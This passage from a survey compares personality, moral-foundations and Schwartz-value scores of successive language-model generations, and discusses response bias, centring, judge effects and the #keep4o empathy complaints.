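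If scores on the published and fresh items both rise by 0.4, memorized wording is not the cause, but flattery still could be, because it affects fresh items too. The tester should then repeat the fresh items in batches of 20, with forced choice if possible. A rise that appears only when items are given in batches reflects how the newer version responds to a recognisable test. If scores change on the fresh items but not on the published ones, the model may be reproducing a remembered profile, or the fresh items may be measuring something else. The human answers can help decide which.

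Fresh items stop being useful once they are published, and possibly once a tester types them into an app whose developer trains on conversations. It helps to write several sets at once and give all of them to the current version while it is still available. The tester can then publish one set with each comparison, so that others can check it, and keep the rest for later releases.

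## Comparing personality scores across generations

Studies of language models' personality scores have used different inventories, wordings and numbers of runs, and few have checked for answer style or memorized items. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare, but a change within one study can be informative if the researchers tested both model versions in the same way. Results for withdrawn models are a historical record and don't show how current products would score.

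### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

The earliest series covers three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, all since withdrawn. For *RealBehavior* (2023), researchers at Fudan University gave them the 120-item IPIP-NEO and a 100-item Big Five scale. They ran each model once at temperature 0 and four times at each of four higher temperatures. Changing the temperature made little difference to the scores.

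| Trait | IPIP-NEO-120: 001, 002, 003 | 100-item scale: 001, 002, 003 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.49, 3.55, 3.57 | 3.01, 3.22, 3.42 |
| Agreeableness | 2.66, 2.89, 4.20 | 3.42, 3.51, 4.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.95, 3.25, 4.67 | 3.21, 3.42, 4.73 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 2.12, 2.11, 2.61 | 2.48, 2.55, 3.77 |
| Openness | 3.23, 3.37, 3.89 | 3.45, 3.62, 4.49 |

Scores rose from each model to the next with one exception, and most of the rise came with text-davinci-003. The average scores of 320,128 people fall between those of the second and third models. The first two models mostly chose the neutral option, and only the third began to use the ends of the scale. Much of the apparent growth in character therefore comes from choosing "very accurate" instead of "neither accurate nor inaccurate" on flattering items.

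The two questionnaires show the same direction of change but different levels. They place the emotional stability of text-davinci-003 at 2.61 and 3.77, a gap of 1.16 points, while the IPIP-NEO score rose by only 0.49 over the whole series. Cronbach's alphas were 0.90 or more for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but negative for extraversion. The alphas were calculated across the three models at different temperatures, so the high values partly reflect how far text-davinci-003 had moved on nearly every item. Extraversion scores hardly changed, so the extraversion items had little shared variation.

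The Fudan researchers left out GPT-3.5 Turbo because OpenAI kept updating it, which makes repeated testing difficult. Speed (2023) ran into this difficulty at Sandia National Laboratories in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, after typing a battery of tests, including the Big Five Inventory and the SD3, into ChatGPT on 1, 2 and 9 June and 10 July 2023. GPT-3.5's answers varied a good deal between dates, but Speed ran the tests only once on each date, so the differences could come from changes in the model, ordinary run-to-run variation or both.

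The persona answering the questions may also have changed. Speed asked GPT-3.5 to pretend it was not an AI. Sometimes it explained that it had built a persona from positive human traits, and sometimes that it was answering as a human would. On 28 July GPT-3.5 no longer pretended reliably, and on 4 August both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined to pretend. The versions in this series differ most clearly in their willingness to play a human, which trait scores don't measure.

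In the study of cooperating agents, later GPT models up to GPT-5 scored about as high on agreeableness as text-davinci-003 had. But GPT-4 scored much lower when Salecha and colleagues asked it one item at a time.

### Claude Sonnet in 2025

Shirakashi (2025), in *Personality Convergence in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-44 to eight models ten times each at temperature 1.0, with the items in random order. The self-published paper includes one pair of successive models from the same line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

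| Trait | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.34 | 4.20 | −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.79 | 4.18 | −0.61 |
| Extraversion | 4.12 | 3.79 | −0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 4.89 | 4.34 | −0.55 |
| Neuroticism | 1.69 | 2.00 | +0.31 |

An additive response bias cannot explain the fall in agreeableness. Only a ninth of such a bias remains in that BFI-44 score, so the bias would have had to fall by about five points, and the scale spans only four. But all five scores moved towards the midpoint, which suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 used the ends of the scale less. It averaged exactly 2.00 on every neuroticism item, as if it almost always chose "disagree" where an older model might have chosen "strongly disagree". A tester could describe the newer model as less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic, or as choosing milder answers, and these data do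 not show which is right.

Across all eight models, conscientiousness averaged 4.79 and neuroticism 1.25. Extraversion varied most, from 2.80 for GPT-4.1 to 4.12 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shirakashi gives the standard deviation of conscientiousness across models as 0.26 in one table and 0.072 elsewhere, without explaining the difference. This is a reason for some caution about the paper's claim of near-universal convergence.

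### Personality Bench

EarthPilot's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?* introduces Personality Bench, a June 2026 dataset that covers 31 models from seven developers. EarthPilot, which calls itself a research lab, gave the models 13 instruments, including the Big Five, the Short Dark Triad (SD3) and HEXACO. Each model answered once as itself and once as a typical human.

EarthPilot reports that all the developers' models describe themselves similarly, as highly open and low on the Dark Triad. They also describe people as worse than themselves. For example, they rated an imagined typical human 1.69 points higher on neuroticism than they rated themselves. One would expect this pattern from flattering self-description, however the models behave in use.

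The most quotable results concern changes within families:

| Models | Trait | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus over six releases, then Claude Fable 5 | Agreeableness | 5.00 falling to 4.42, then 4.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Narcissism | 4.29, then 2.00 |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3, compared with GPT-5 | Narcissism | 3.44, compared with about 2.40 |

EarthPilot ran each Claude model five times. The oldest model's average of exactly 5.00 means it gave the most agreeable answer to every item in every run. The next model could only match that score or fall below it, so a fall is less surprising than it looks. Random variation between runs is still an unlikely cause of the 0.58 fall. The newer model's runs would need a standard deviation of about 0.65, which is very large for a trait average, to put the fall within two standard errors. The later rise of 0.22 is less certain,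 because a standard deviation of 0.17 in both models would put it within two standard errors.

Running the test five times does not remove the other sources of error. EarthPilot collected 129,720 answers in 4,324 requests, or 30 answers per request. Batches of that size encourage the shift toward flattering answers that Salecha and colleagues measured, so the agreeableness scores may partly reflect how each Claude model responds to an obvious test. A score of 4.42 is still very agreeable. If the model stayed on the agreeable side of every item, it chose the second-highest answer instead of the highest about 58% of the time.

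Gemini's fall of 2.29 points in narcissism is harder to dismiss. Only a third of a bias that shifts every answer by the same amount remains in the SD3's narcissism score, so the bias would have to fall by an impossible amount, almost seven points, to explain the change alone. A change in the model's tendency to give flattering answers could explain it, since most people would rather not look narcissistic, and so could a real change in how the model describes itself. Gemini's old score, like those of o1 and o3, is also hard to reconcile with EarthPilot's claim that every developer's models score low on the Dark Triad.

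EarthPilot suggests that o1 and o3 got this result because their confident reasoning text carries over into their self-descriptions. This is a guess, and differences in training would fit the evidence equally well. A tester who compared o3 with GPT-5 and called the difference a fall in narcissism between generations would be confusing a change of model type with a change of date.

Personality Bench has not been peer reviewed, and parts of it call for caution. EarthPilot appears to describe Claude Fable 5's score on HEXACO's honesty-humility trait as below the average of all models in one place and as the highest in another. According to the headline of a draft write-up, Mistral Large chose the top of the scale for every item, a common sign of response bias. EarthPilot also gives each model a label, such as "the drifting saint", based on its rank among the others. Ranks exaggerate small gaps,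 and most of the variance between models' scores comes from response bias. The dataset is useful for finding changes worth retesting with balanced items in separate conversations.

### Comparing ordinary answers

Questionnaires rely on a model's description of itself, whereas Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compare models' answers to ordinary questions. They have since extended their toolkit to 2026 models. They sent each model the same 500 English prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and paired each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits, such as friendliness, length and use of bold text.

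The resulting score, called strength, multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of prompts on which the judge could choose between the answers. This simplifies to

strength = (w − l) / n

where w is the number of prompts on which the new model shows the trait more than GPT-4o, l the number on which it shows it less, and n the total. If the judge finds the new model friendlier on 300 of the 500 prompts, GPT-4o friendlier on 100 and no difference on the rest, the strength is 0.4. The possible range is −1 to +1.

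| Compared with GPT-4o | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5.1 Chat | GPT-5.3 Chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.23 | −0.85 | −0.58 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| More bold and italics | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.43 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Friendlier | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.48 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| More empathetic | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Compliments the question more | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
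| More confident | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

To summarise a family's stability, the researchers took the largest difference between any two of its versions on each trait and averaged these differences over the 40 traits. The result was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. The three ChatGPT models came out over a shorter period than the models of the other two families, so time between releases alone does not explain their greater instability.

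Four length and formatting traits (longer, more concise, more structured, more bold and italics) contribute about two-fifths of ChatGPT's total. Without them, the averages fall to about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. ChatGPT remains the least stable, but its average is about 40% higher than Gemini's instead of double. The average also depends on which traits the prompts bring out. Agreeing with a user who is factually wrong scores about zero for every model, probably because few of the 500 prompts contain a mistake to agree with.

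The choice of judge also affects the results for some traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same pairs and reached the same broad verdict on 78% of the OpenAI comparisons and 68% of the Gemini ones. Both rated GPT-5.1 Chat's responses as much shorter and less friendly than GPT-5 Chat's, and both found that Gemini's compliments almost vanished after 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro far more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it less polite (−0.22). A claim that Gemini became ruder would therefore depend largely on which judge was used.

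Gemini's compliments and enthusiasm declined between the same two models as its questionnaire score for narcissism, so something about the way Gemini presents itself probably did change, though flattering users less is not the same as being less narcissistic. For Claude, the two methods gave opposite results. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, BFI-44 agreeableness fell by 0.55, while friendliness relative to GPT-4o rose from −0.17 to −0.02 and empathy from −0.09 to 0.04.

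Two models with almost the same name can differ more than two successive generations do. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, while a separate experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the experimental version's published responses with new ones from the public model. The experimental version was more enthusiastic (strength 0.95), friendlier (0.92) and more verbose (0.97). Meta never released the experimental version to the public, so comparing it with its successor would not measure the change between public generations.

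### Letting the model choose a trait

A third method measures which character traits a model adopts when it has a choice. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, told each model to take on one of two traits, such as "patient" or "poetic", for the rest of the conversation without announcing its choice. GLM-4.5 Air, a model with little or no post-training, then judged from the reply which trait the model had chosen. Each model went through 10,256 trials with pairs drawn from 144 traits. The paper uses the results to rank each model's traits by Elo score, a type of rating used in chess.

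From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, the rank correlation was 0.831, so the overall order stayed similar. Some traits still moved a long way:

| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 9 | 1 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 |
| Poetic | 29 | 124 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 |

"Conservative" rose by 61 places, while "idealistic" fell by 62 and "enthusiastic" by 47. Each trait appeared in only about 142 trials per model, so a shift of a few places could be noise, but a shift of 95 places could not plausibly be. The use of a single judge is a larger source of uncertainty.

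The correlation of 0.831 between GPT-5.1 and its predecessor falls within the range for models from different developers. Across nine such models, correlations ran from 0.636 to 0.906 and averaged 0.763. The highest was between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so by this measure GPT-5.1 is more similar to a competitor's model than to its own predecessor.

The nine models were most alike in the traits they chose most often, such as "systematic" and "analytical", and fairly alike in those they avoided, such as "foolish" and "sycophantic". They differed most on traits in the middle of the ranking, such as "poetic" and "playful". Reporting only the top few traits will therefore make successive models look more alike than they are.

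### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, and many users found it colder than GPT-4o. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, many complaining that newer models had lost their empathy.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, in which a user seeks help with a mental health problem or relies on a chatbot for company. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each responded to the same user messages in five runs of every conversation, producing 2,100 responses in total. An automated system built on a language model scored each response from 1 to 10 on six aspects of psychological safety.

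GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini had average empathy scores between 8.73 and 8.83, with no significant difference (p = 0.115). Crisis detection, meaning how well a model recognises that the user may be in danger, rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 8.93 for o4-mini and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. Advice safety, which is lower when a model gives advice better left to a professional, fell from 9.70 to 9.39 and 9.28 across the same models. The gap in crisis detection was wider in the conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, where GPT-4o averaged 3.6 on the second and third turns and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

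The researchers suggest that people remember a conversation by its most intense moments. GPT-4o's output varied more, so it may have produced more of the striking responses that users treasured, along with failures that a person in crisis would struggle to notice. The researchers also suggest that users saw GPT-4o's consistent refusal to give medical advice as a sign of care. If so, users noticed a real change but misidentified it.

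This explanation is plausible but untested, because no users took part. The finding about empathy also has weak points. All the models received a system prompt to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in their default warmth. The scores were close to the top of the scale, leaving little room for a difference to appear. The study also compared GPT-4o with two small or specialised models, but most of the people complaining had moved to another model.

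Other measurements suggest that the users were partly right about the tone. GPT-5.1 ranked "enthusiastic" and "poetic" far lower than GPT-4o did, and Findeis and colleagues' judges found GPT-5.1 Chat less friendly than GPT-4o and slightly less empathetic. But they found GPT-5 Chat friendlier and more empathetic than GPT-4o, which contradicts the complaints of August 2025. That comparison used the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had since changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times, so the users may have been missing a different version from the one tested.

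Complaints from many users are a good reason to look for a change, but weak evidence of what changed. Testers should measure several qualities, including some nobody has complained about, and have people rate answers from both versions without knowing which is which. Otherwise, people who know their favourite model is gone may find any replacement cold.

### What held and what moved

The table rates the evidence that the scores or the text changed or stayed the same. A steady score may still reflect flattering answers, and a strong rating does not mean that a trait produced the result.

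| Trait | Result | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | Held since text-davinci-003 | 4.67 and 4.73 for that model, and 4.18 to 5.00 for all eight models that Shirakashi tested | Moderate |
| High agreeableness in GPT models | Held since text-davinci-003 | 4.2 to 4.4 on several inventories up to GPT-5, but lower with one item per prompt | Moderate |
| High openness | Held | EarthPilot found it in models from all seven developers; the average was 3.86 in 2025 | Moderate to weak |
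| Low neuroticism | Held since 2025, after higher scores in the GPT-3 series | 1.00 to 2.00 in 2025 and low again in 2026, on different inventories | Moderate to weak |
| Agreeableness in Claude | Unclear | Questionnaire scores fell by more than half a point in two lines of models, while ordinary answers became no less friendly | Weak |
| Extraversion | Unclear | Large differences between models and poor reliability in the GPT-3 series | Weak |
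| Narcissism in Gemini | Fell | A very large change, but from one unreviewed dataset | Weak to moderate |
| Length and formatting in ChatGPT | Moved | Changes of about one point in strength, on which both of Findeis and colleagues' judges agreed | Strong |
| Compliments in Gemini | Fell after 2.5 Pro | Both judges agreed | Strong |
| Friendliness in ChatGPT | Fell with GPT-5.1, then partly recovered | Both judges agreed on the direction, less on the size | Moderate |
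| Poetic and enthusiastic character in GPT models | Fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 | Drops of 95 and 47 places in the ranking by Krishna and colleagues, with one judge | Moderate |
| Empathy in GPT models | Unclear | No difference in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, small moves in both directions in ordinary answers | Weak |
| Crisis detection in GPT models | Improved | Significant across 14 scenarios, with one automated scorer and mismatched model sizes | Moderate |

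## Comparing moral foundations and Schwartz values across generations

Psychologists treat the Big Five as separate dimensions, so a model's agreeableness score doesn't help predict its openness score. But moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of values predict which scores should rise and fall together, so a tester can check whether a model's scores fit the predicted pattern as well as rank them. This check is relevant to what Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence, which is whether a quality such as loyalty means the same thing in a language model as in a person. If a model's loyalty score moves with scores that are unrelated to loyalty in people, a higher score may not mean that the new version is more loyal.

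### What the theories predict

Moral foundations theory calls care and fairness "individualising" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity (some tests call it sanctity) "binding" because they hold groups together. People who score high on one foundation tend to score high on the others in its group. American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five foundations more evenly, so people tend to interpret moral scores politically.

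Schwartz's theory makes more specific predictions, because each of the ten values has a place on the circle. Benevolence lies next to universalism and across from power and achievement. If a new version gives more weight to power, achievement should also rise, while universalism and benevolence should fall. If power and universalism both rise, the tester should first suspect a change in answer style.

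Both theories describe how respondents differ from one another and do not predict the order of average scores. Most people could rank benevolence first and tradition near the bottom, even though the two are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Testing the structure of either theory therefore requires many respondents, or one respondent under many conditions.

### Centring two profiles

Schwartz's advice to subtract each respondent's mean rating from their answers matters most when comparing model versions, since one version may give lower ratings than the other throughout.

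The example below gives scores for two invented versions of a model on the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6. For simplicity, the mean is the average of the ten value scores, not of all 40 items.

| Value | Older, raw | Newer, raw | Older, centred | Newer, centred | Rank in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.0 | 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 1 |
| Universalism | 4.9 | 4.4 | +1.1 | +1.1 | 2 |
| Self-direction | 4.6 | 4.1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 3 |
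| Security | 4.2 | 3.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 4 |
| Conformity | 3.9 | 3.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 5 |
| Stimulation | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 6 |
| Hedonism | 3.4 | 2.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 7 |
| Achievement | 3.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 8 |
| Tradition | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 9 |
| Power | 2.3 | 1.8 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 10 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | |

Every score fell by half a point in the new model, so its priorities are identical to the old model's. A tester who looked only at benevolence would wrongly report that the new model cares less about others.

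Centring can also make a score appear to change when the answers behind it did not. Suppose the newer version had given the same answers as the older one except on power, which rose from 2.3 to 4.3. The mean would rise by 0.2, so the other nine centred scores would each fall by 0.2. Power would move from tenth place to fourth, but the other nine values would keep their order, so rank order is a useful check on centred scores. Centred scores also move further from zero when a version spreads its answers more widely around its mean, while ranks stay the same, so a comparison of centred scores should report the spread too.

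### Moral foundations

The broadest comparison of models with people uses the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of someone breaking a moral rule. They cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, plus harmless breaches of social norms. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six providers to rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, with each vignette in a separate request, and compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

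On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty, and OpenAI's models gave loyalty violations particularly low ratings. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, but did not test this.

The pattern across successive models is less precise because Kirgis read it from a plot that reduces all the ratings to two dimensions. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo form their own cluster. The newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lie far from the human sample, in the direction of lower loyalty and authority and higher care, fairness and liberty. Smaller and earlier models lie closer to the human sample, as do models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. The paper doesn't give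 scores for individual versions, so readers can't calculate how much the authority score fell between, say, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These results call for caution. The main text describes 116 vignettes, but the appendix describes a table of 100 questions and 16 sets of responses, fewer than the 21 models listed. Scoring also differed between models. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning ones, the score was the sum of the three most probable ratings, each multiplied by its probability. If those probabilities add up to 0.96, the missing 0.04 counts as a rating of zero, which lowers the score slightly. For all other models, the score was the average of ten answers. This difference could explain a small part of OpenAI's distance from the rest, but it is unlikely to explain why loyalty stands out.

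The correlations between foundations only partly matched the theory. Across models, loyalty, authority and sanctity had the strongest rank correlations with one another, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. Care and fairness did not correlate strongly, and care correlated with sanctity and authority instead. Kirgis thinks this is because every provider works to prevent toxic output, which raises a model's care score regardless of its other scores. A higher care score in a new model may therefore come from safety training and imply little about its fairness score.

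Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models the MFQ-2 in eight languages, 100 times per language. This revised questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to their contribution). All four models scored highest on care and lowest on equality, both in the group of languages that Aksoy classes as Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) and in the other group (Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese).

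Aksoy compared models at one date and did not set out to study generations, but two of the four came from OpenAI. Their average scores in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese were:

| Foundation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| Proportionality | 3.30 | 3.96 |
| Authority | 3.24 | 3.81 |
| Loyalty | 3.24 | 3.60 |
| Purity | 3.06 | 3.21 |
| Equality | 2.74 | 3.08 |

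Every score is higher for GPT-4o mini, and authority rises by more than half a point, but the order of the six foundations is the same in both models. The order is also the same in both for the Western languages, where loyalty comes just ahead of authority and the scores hardly differ. The statistical test for GPT-4o mini's purity scores contradicts the printed averages, perhaps because the two language groups were swapped, but purity comes fifth either way.

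The two studies seem to disagree about fairness and loyalty. Models judged fairness violations harshly in the vignettes but gave equality their lowest MFQ-2 scores. The difference may come from the content of the items. One fairness vignette describes a student copying exam answers, and a respondent can condemn cheating without wanting everyone to have the same resources. On loyalty, the scores of both OpenAI models in Aksoy's study did not differ significantly from those of people answering in the same languages, whereas the vignette study found its widest gap on loyalty. Rating one's own loyalty is a different task from judging someone else's disloyalty, and the human samples differed too. A claim that models undervalue loyalty therefore needs to name the instrument.

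### Schwartz values in successive models

Language models are usually reported to score high on universalism and benevolence and low on power. The largest test with successive versions, *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), supports most of this. It uses new items instead of the PVQ, which models may have memorized. Han, Choi and colleagues took 104 real questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. Then 681 people, about 46 per reply, rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and completed a short PVQ. A reply became an item for a value if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's scores on that value.

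Between February and April 2025, the researchers put the same question to 44 models. They set temperature to 0 and used three wordings, each with the answer options in both orders, then subtracted each model's mean score from its scores.

The items are realistic, but some are doubtful. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs of reply and value would reach a correlation of 0.3 in either direction by chance. That is roughly 220 of the 5,200 pairs, and only 549 passed. One item for power is a reply describing love as emotional connection that needs nurturing through communication. Han and colleagues also report Cronbach's alphas of 0.76 to 0.96 across models. These alphas are weaker evidence than they look, because the items for a value all point the same way, and Meyer and colleagues found that answer style alone can produce high alphas on such scales.

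The researchers conclude that models rank benevolence, security and self-direction highest, but in the main results, which cover 27 of the 44 models, universalism scores slightly above security. The average centred scores are 0.43 for benevolence, 0.31 for self-direction, 0.27 for universalism and 0.26 for security. Universalism falls to fourth only when the other 17 models, several of them very small, are included. The lowest averages are for tradition (−0.35), achievement (−0.26) and power (−0.16). Power was the lowest value for only two of the 27 models, both Claude 3 models.

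The data include several successive versions, tested in the same period with the same prompts:

| Version | Benevolence | Universalism | Security | Self-direction | Power | Achievement | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.62 | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.53 |
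| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| Mistral Small, September 2024 | −0.22 | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.57 |
| Mistral Small, January 2025 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.52 | −0.74 |

GPT-4o's benevolence score fell by a third between May and November, but the order of its ten values hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96). Han and colleagues describe a gradual decline in four values, but their figures support this only for benevolence and universalism. Of the other two, achievement rose, and self-direction fell and then partly recovered.

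Claude Sonnet moved the other way, with Claude 3 Sonnet rating all values nearly alike and each later version separating them more sharply. The order of the values barely changed from 3.5 to 3.7 (rank correlation 0.99). Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, had an even flatter profile than Claude 3 Haiku.

Mistral Small is the one clear reversal, with a rank correlation close to zero between its two versions. The researchers call it a substantial realignment. Another explanation is that the September version answered "not like me" to nearly every item, so a few exceptions determined its ranking. On the Big Five items, which the researchers did not centre, its answers averaged 1.9 to 2.4 on the six-point scale, while the January version's averaged 3.5 to 4.3.

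The spread also tends to increase with model size. The variance of a model's ten scores rose from 0.011 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.079 for the 27-billion version, and from 0.002 to 0.249 between the 1.5-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen2.5. The smallest Qwen model was an exception, at 0.113. A large new model will therefore tend to look more principled than a small old one, even if both have the same priorities.

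Reasoning also raised benevolence, from 0.65 to 0.95 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 0.65 to 0.81 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers suggest that working step by step reinforces ethical leanings. But in Claude, security and self-direction rose by about as much as benevolence, so reasoning may just make models give firmer answers. The effect on universalism was less consistent, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored lower on it (0.23) than any of the three GPT-4o snapshots.

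### Testing the circle

The 27 sets of published scores also allow a rough test of Schwartz's structure, by correlating pairs of values across models.

| Pair | Position on the circle | Correlation across 27 models |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | Neighbours | +0.84 |
| Benevolence and power | Opposite sides | −0.76 |
| Benevolence and tradition | Neighbours | −0.49 |

The third pair contradicts the theory. Centring makes correlations slightly negative on average, but not enough to explain this one. The other two pairs may fit the theory for a reason unrelated to it. If some models give the same profile as others but with bigger differences between values, any two values that models rate high will correlate positively, and any value they rate high will correlate negatively with any they rate low. The models' shared low rating of tradition would then also explain the third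 pair.

A more direct test is to change one of a model's values and measure the others. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to value power, its power score rose by 0.55 and achievement by 0.49, while universalism fell by 1.10, all as Schwartz's circle predicts. Telling it to value tradition raised conformity by 0.75 and security by 0.57, which also fits, but it lowered benevolence by 0.75, nearly as much as telling it to value power did (0.86). GPT-4o apparently portrays a traditional person as uncaring. A higher tradition score in a new version is therefore no reason to expect higher benevolence, as it might be in people.

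### Sorting cards

On a rating scale, a model can rate every item highly. In a Q-sort, respondents must place cards in columns from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of cards per column. Every respondent therefore has the same mean and spread, so the scores don't need to be centred afterwards. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people from 22 countries and 12 models sort 140 moral statements this way. Each model did the sort ten times at each of two temperatures. It ranked all the statements in one reply, and the researchers then divided the ranking into columns.

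The people's sorts fell into three stances, which the researchers named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Together these give each statement a position in a three-dimensional map. The researchers built a similar map for each model and scored how well the two matched after rotating one onto the other, with 1 for a perfect match. The results for two families at temperature 0 were:

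| Model | Match with the human map | Average correlation between the model's own ten sorts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that how recent a model is does little to predict how well it matches people. The last column suggests a further problem, since the models in these two families that repeated their sorts most closely nearly always had the lowest match. The human map comes from differences between people, but a model's map comes from differences between its own repeated sorts. GPT-5.2's lower match than GPT-5.1's may therefore mean only that it sorts more consistently.

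The method needs variation between sorts to build a map, so it failed for two of the Qwen3 models, which each produced the same sort all ten times, even at temperature 0.7. Sampling would normally swap at least a few of the 140 statements, so these models may have been copying a fixed order instead of weighing the statements.

A simpler measure correlates a model's average ranking with each of the three human stances and keeps the highest correlation. Across models, the median was 0.14 and the maximum 0.33, so no model's priorities were close to any of the three stances.

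### Whether a ranking survives a change of context

Zheng and colleagues also reworded the sorting instructions for GPT-5.1. The correlation between its average rankings under the two wordings was 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, with only three sorts per wording. The rankings agreed so little that the wording alone could account for any difference in ranking between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

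GPT-4o scores highest on benevolence by default, but a one-line persona can put security first. Han and colleagues gave the model 25 personas, each stating one fact such as an age group, religion or income. All 25 lowered its benevolence score and raised its security score. In 23 cases, the two changes together exceeded benevolence's lead over security in any of the three GPT-4o snapshots, so security must have overtaken benevolence. These personas included a white person, a Protestant and someone over 80.

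The language of the questions also matters, though it affects individual verdicts more than the order of priorities. In Aksoy's study, switching from the Western languages to the others lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's care score by 0.63 but left care on top. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had 13 open models judge moral dilemmas in six languages and compared their verdicts with those of native speakers. On a 0–1 measure of accuracy, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The best model's explanations were more alike across languages, and weighing consequences was the main approach in all but Hindi. Because the study compares models at one date, it doesn't show whether newer versions have closed the gap. Finding out would require giving older and newer versions the same dilemmas in each language, since testing only in English could miss most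 of the difference.

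## Comparing political test results across generations

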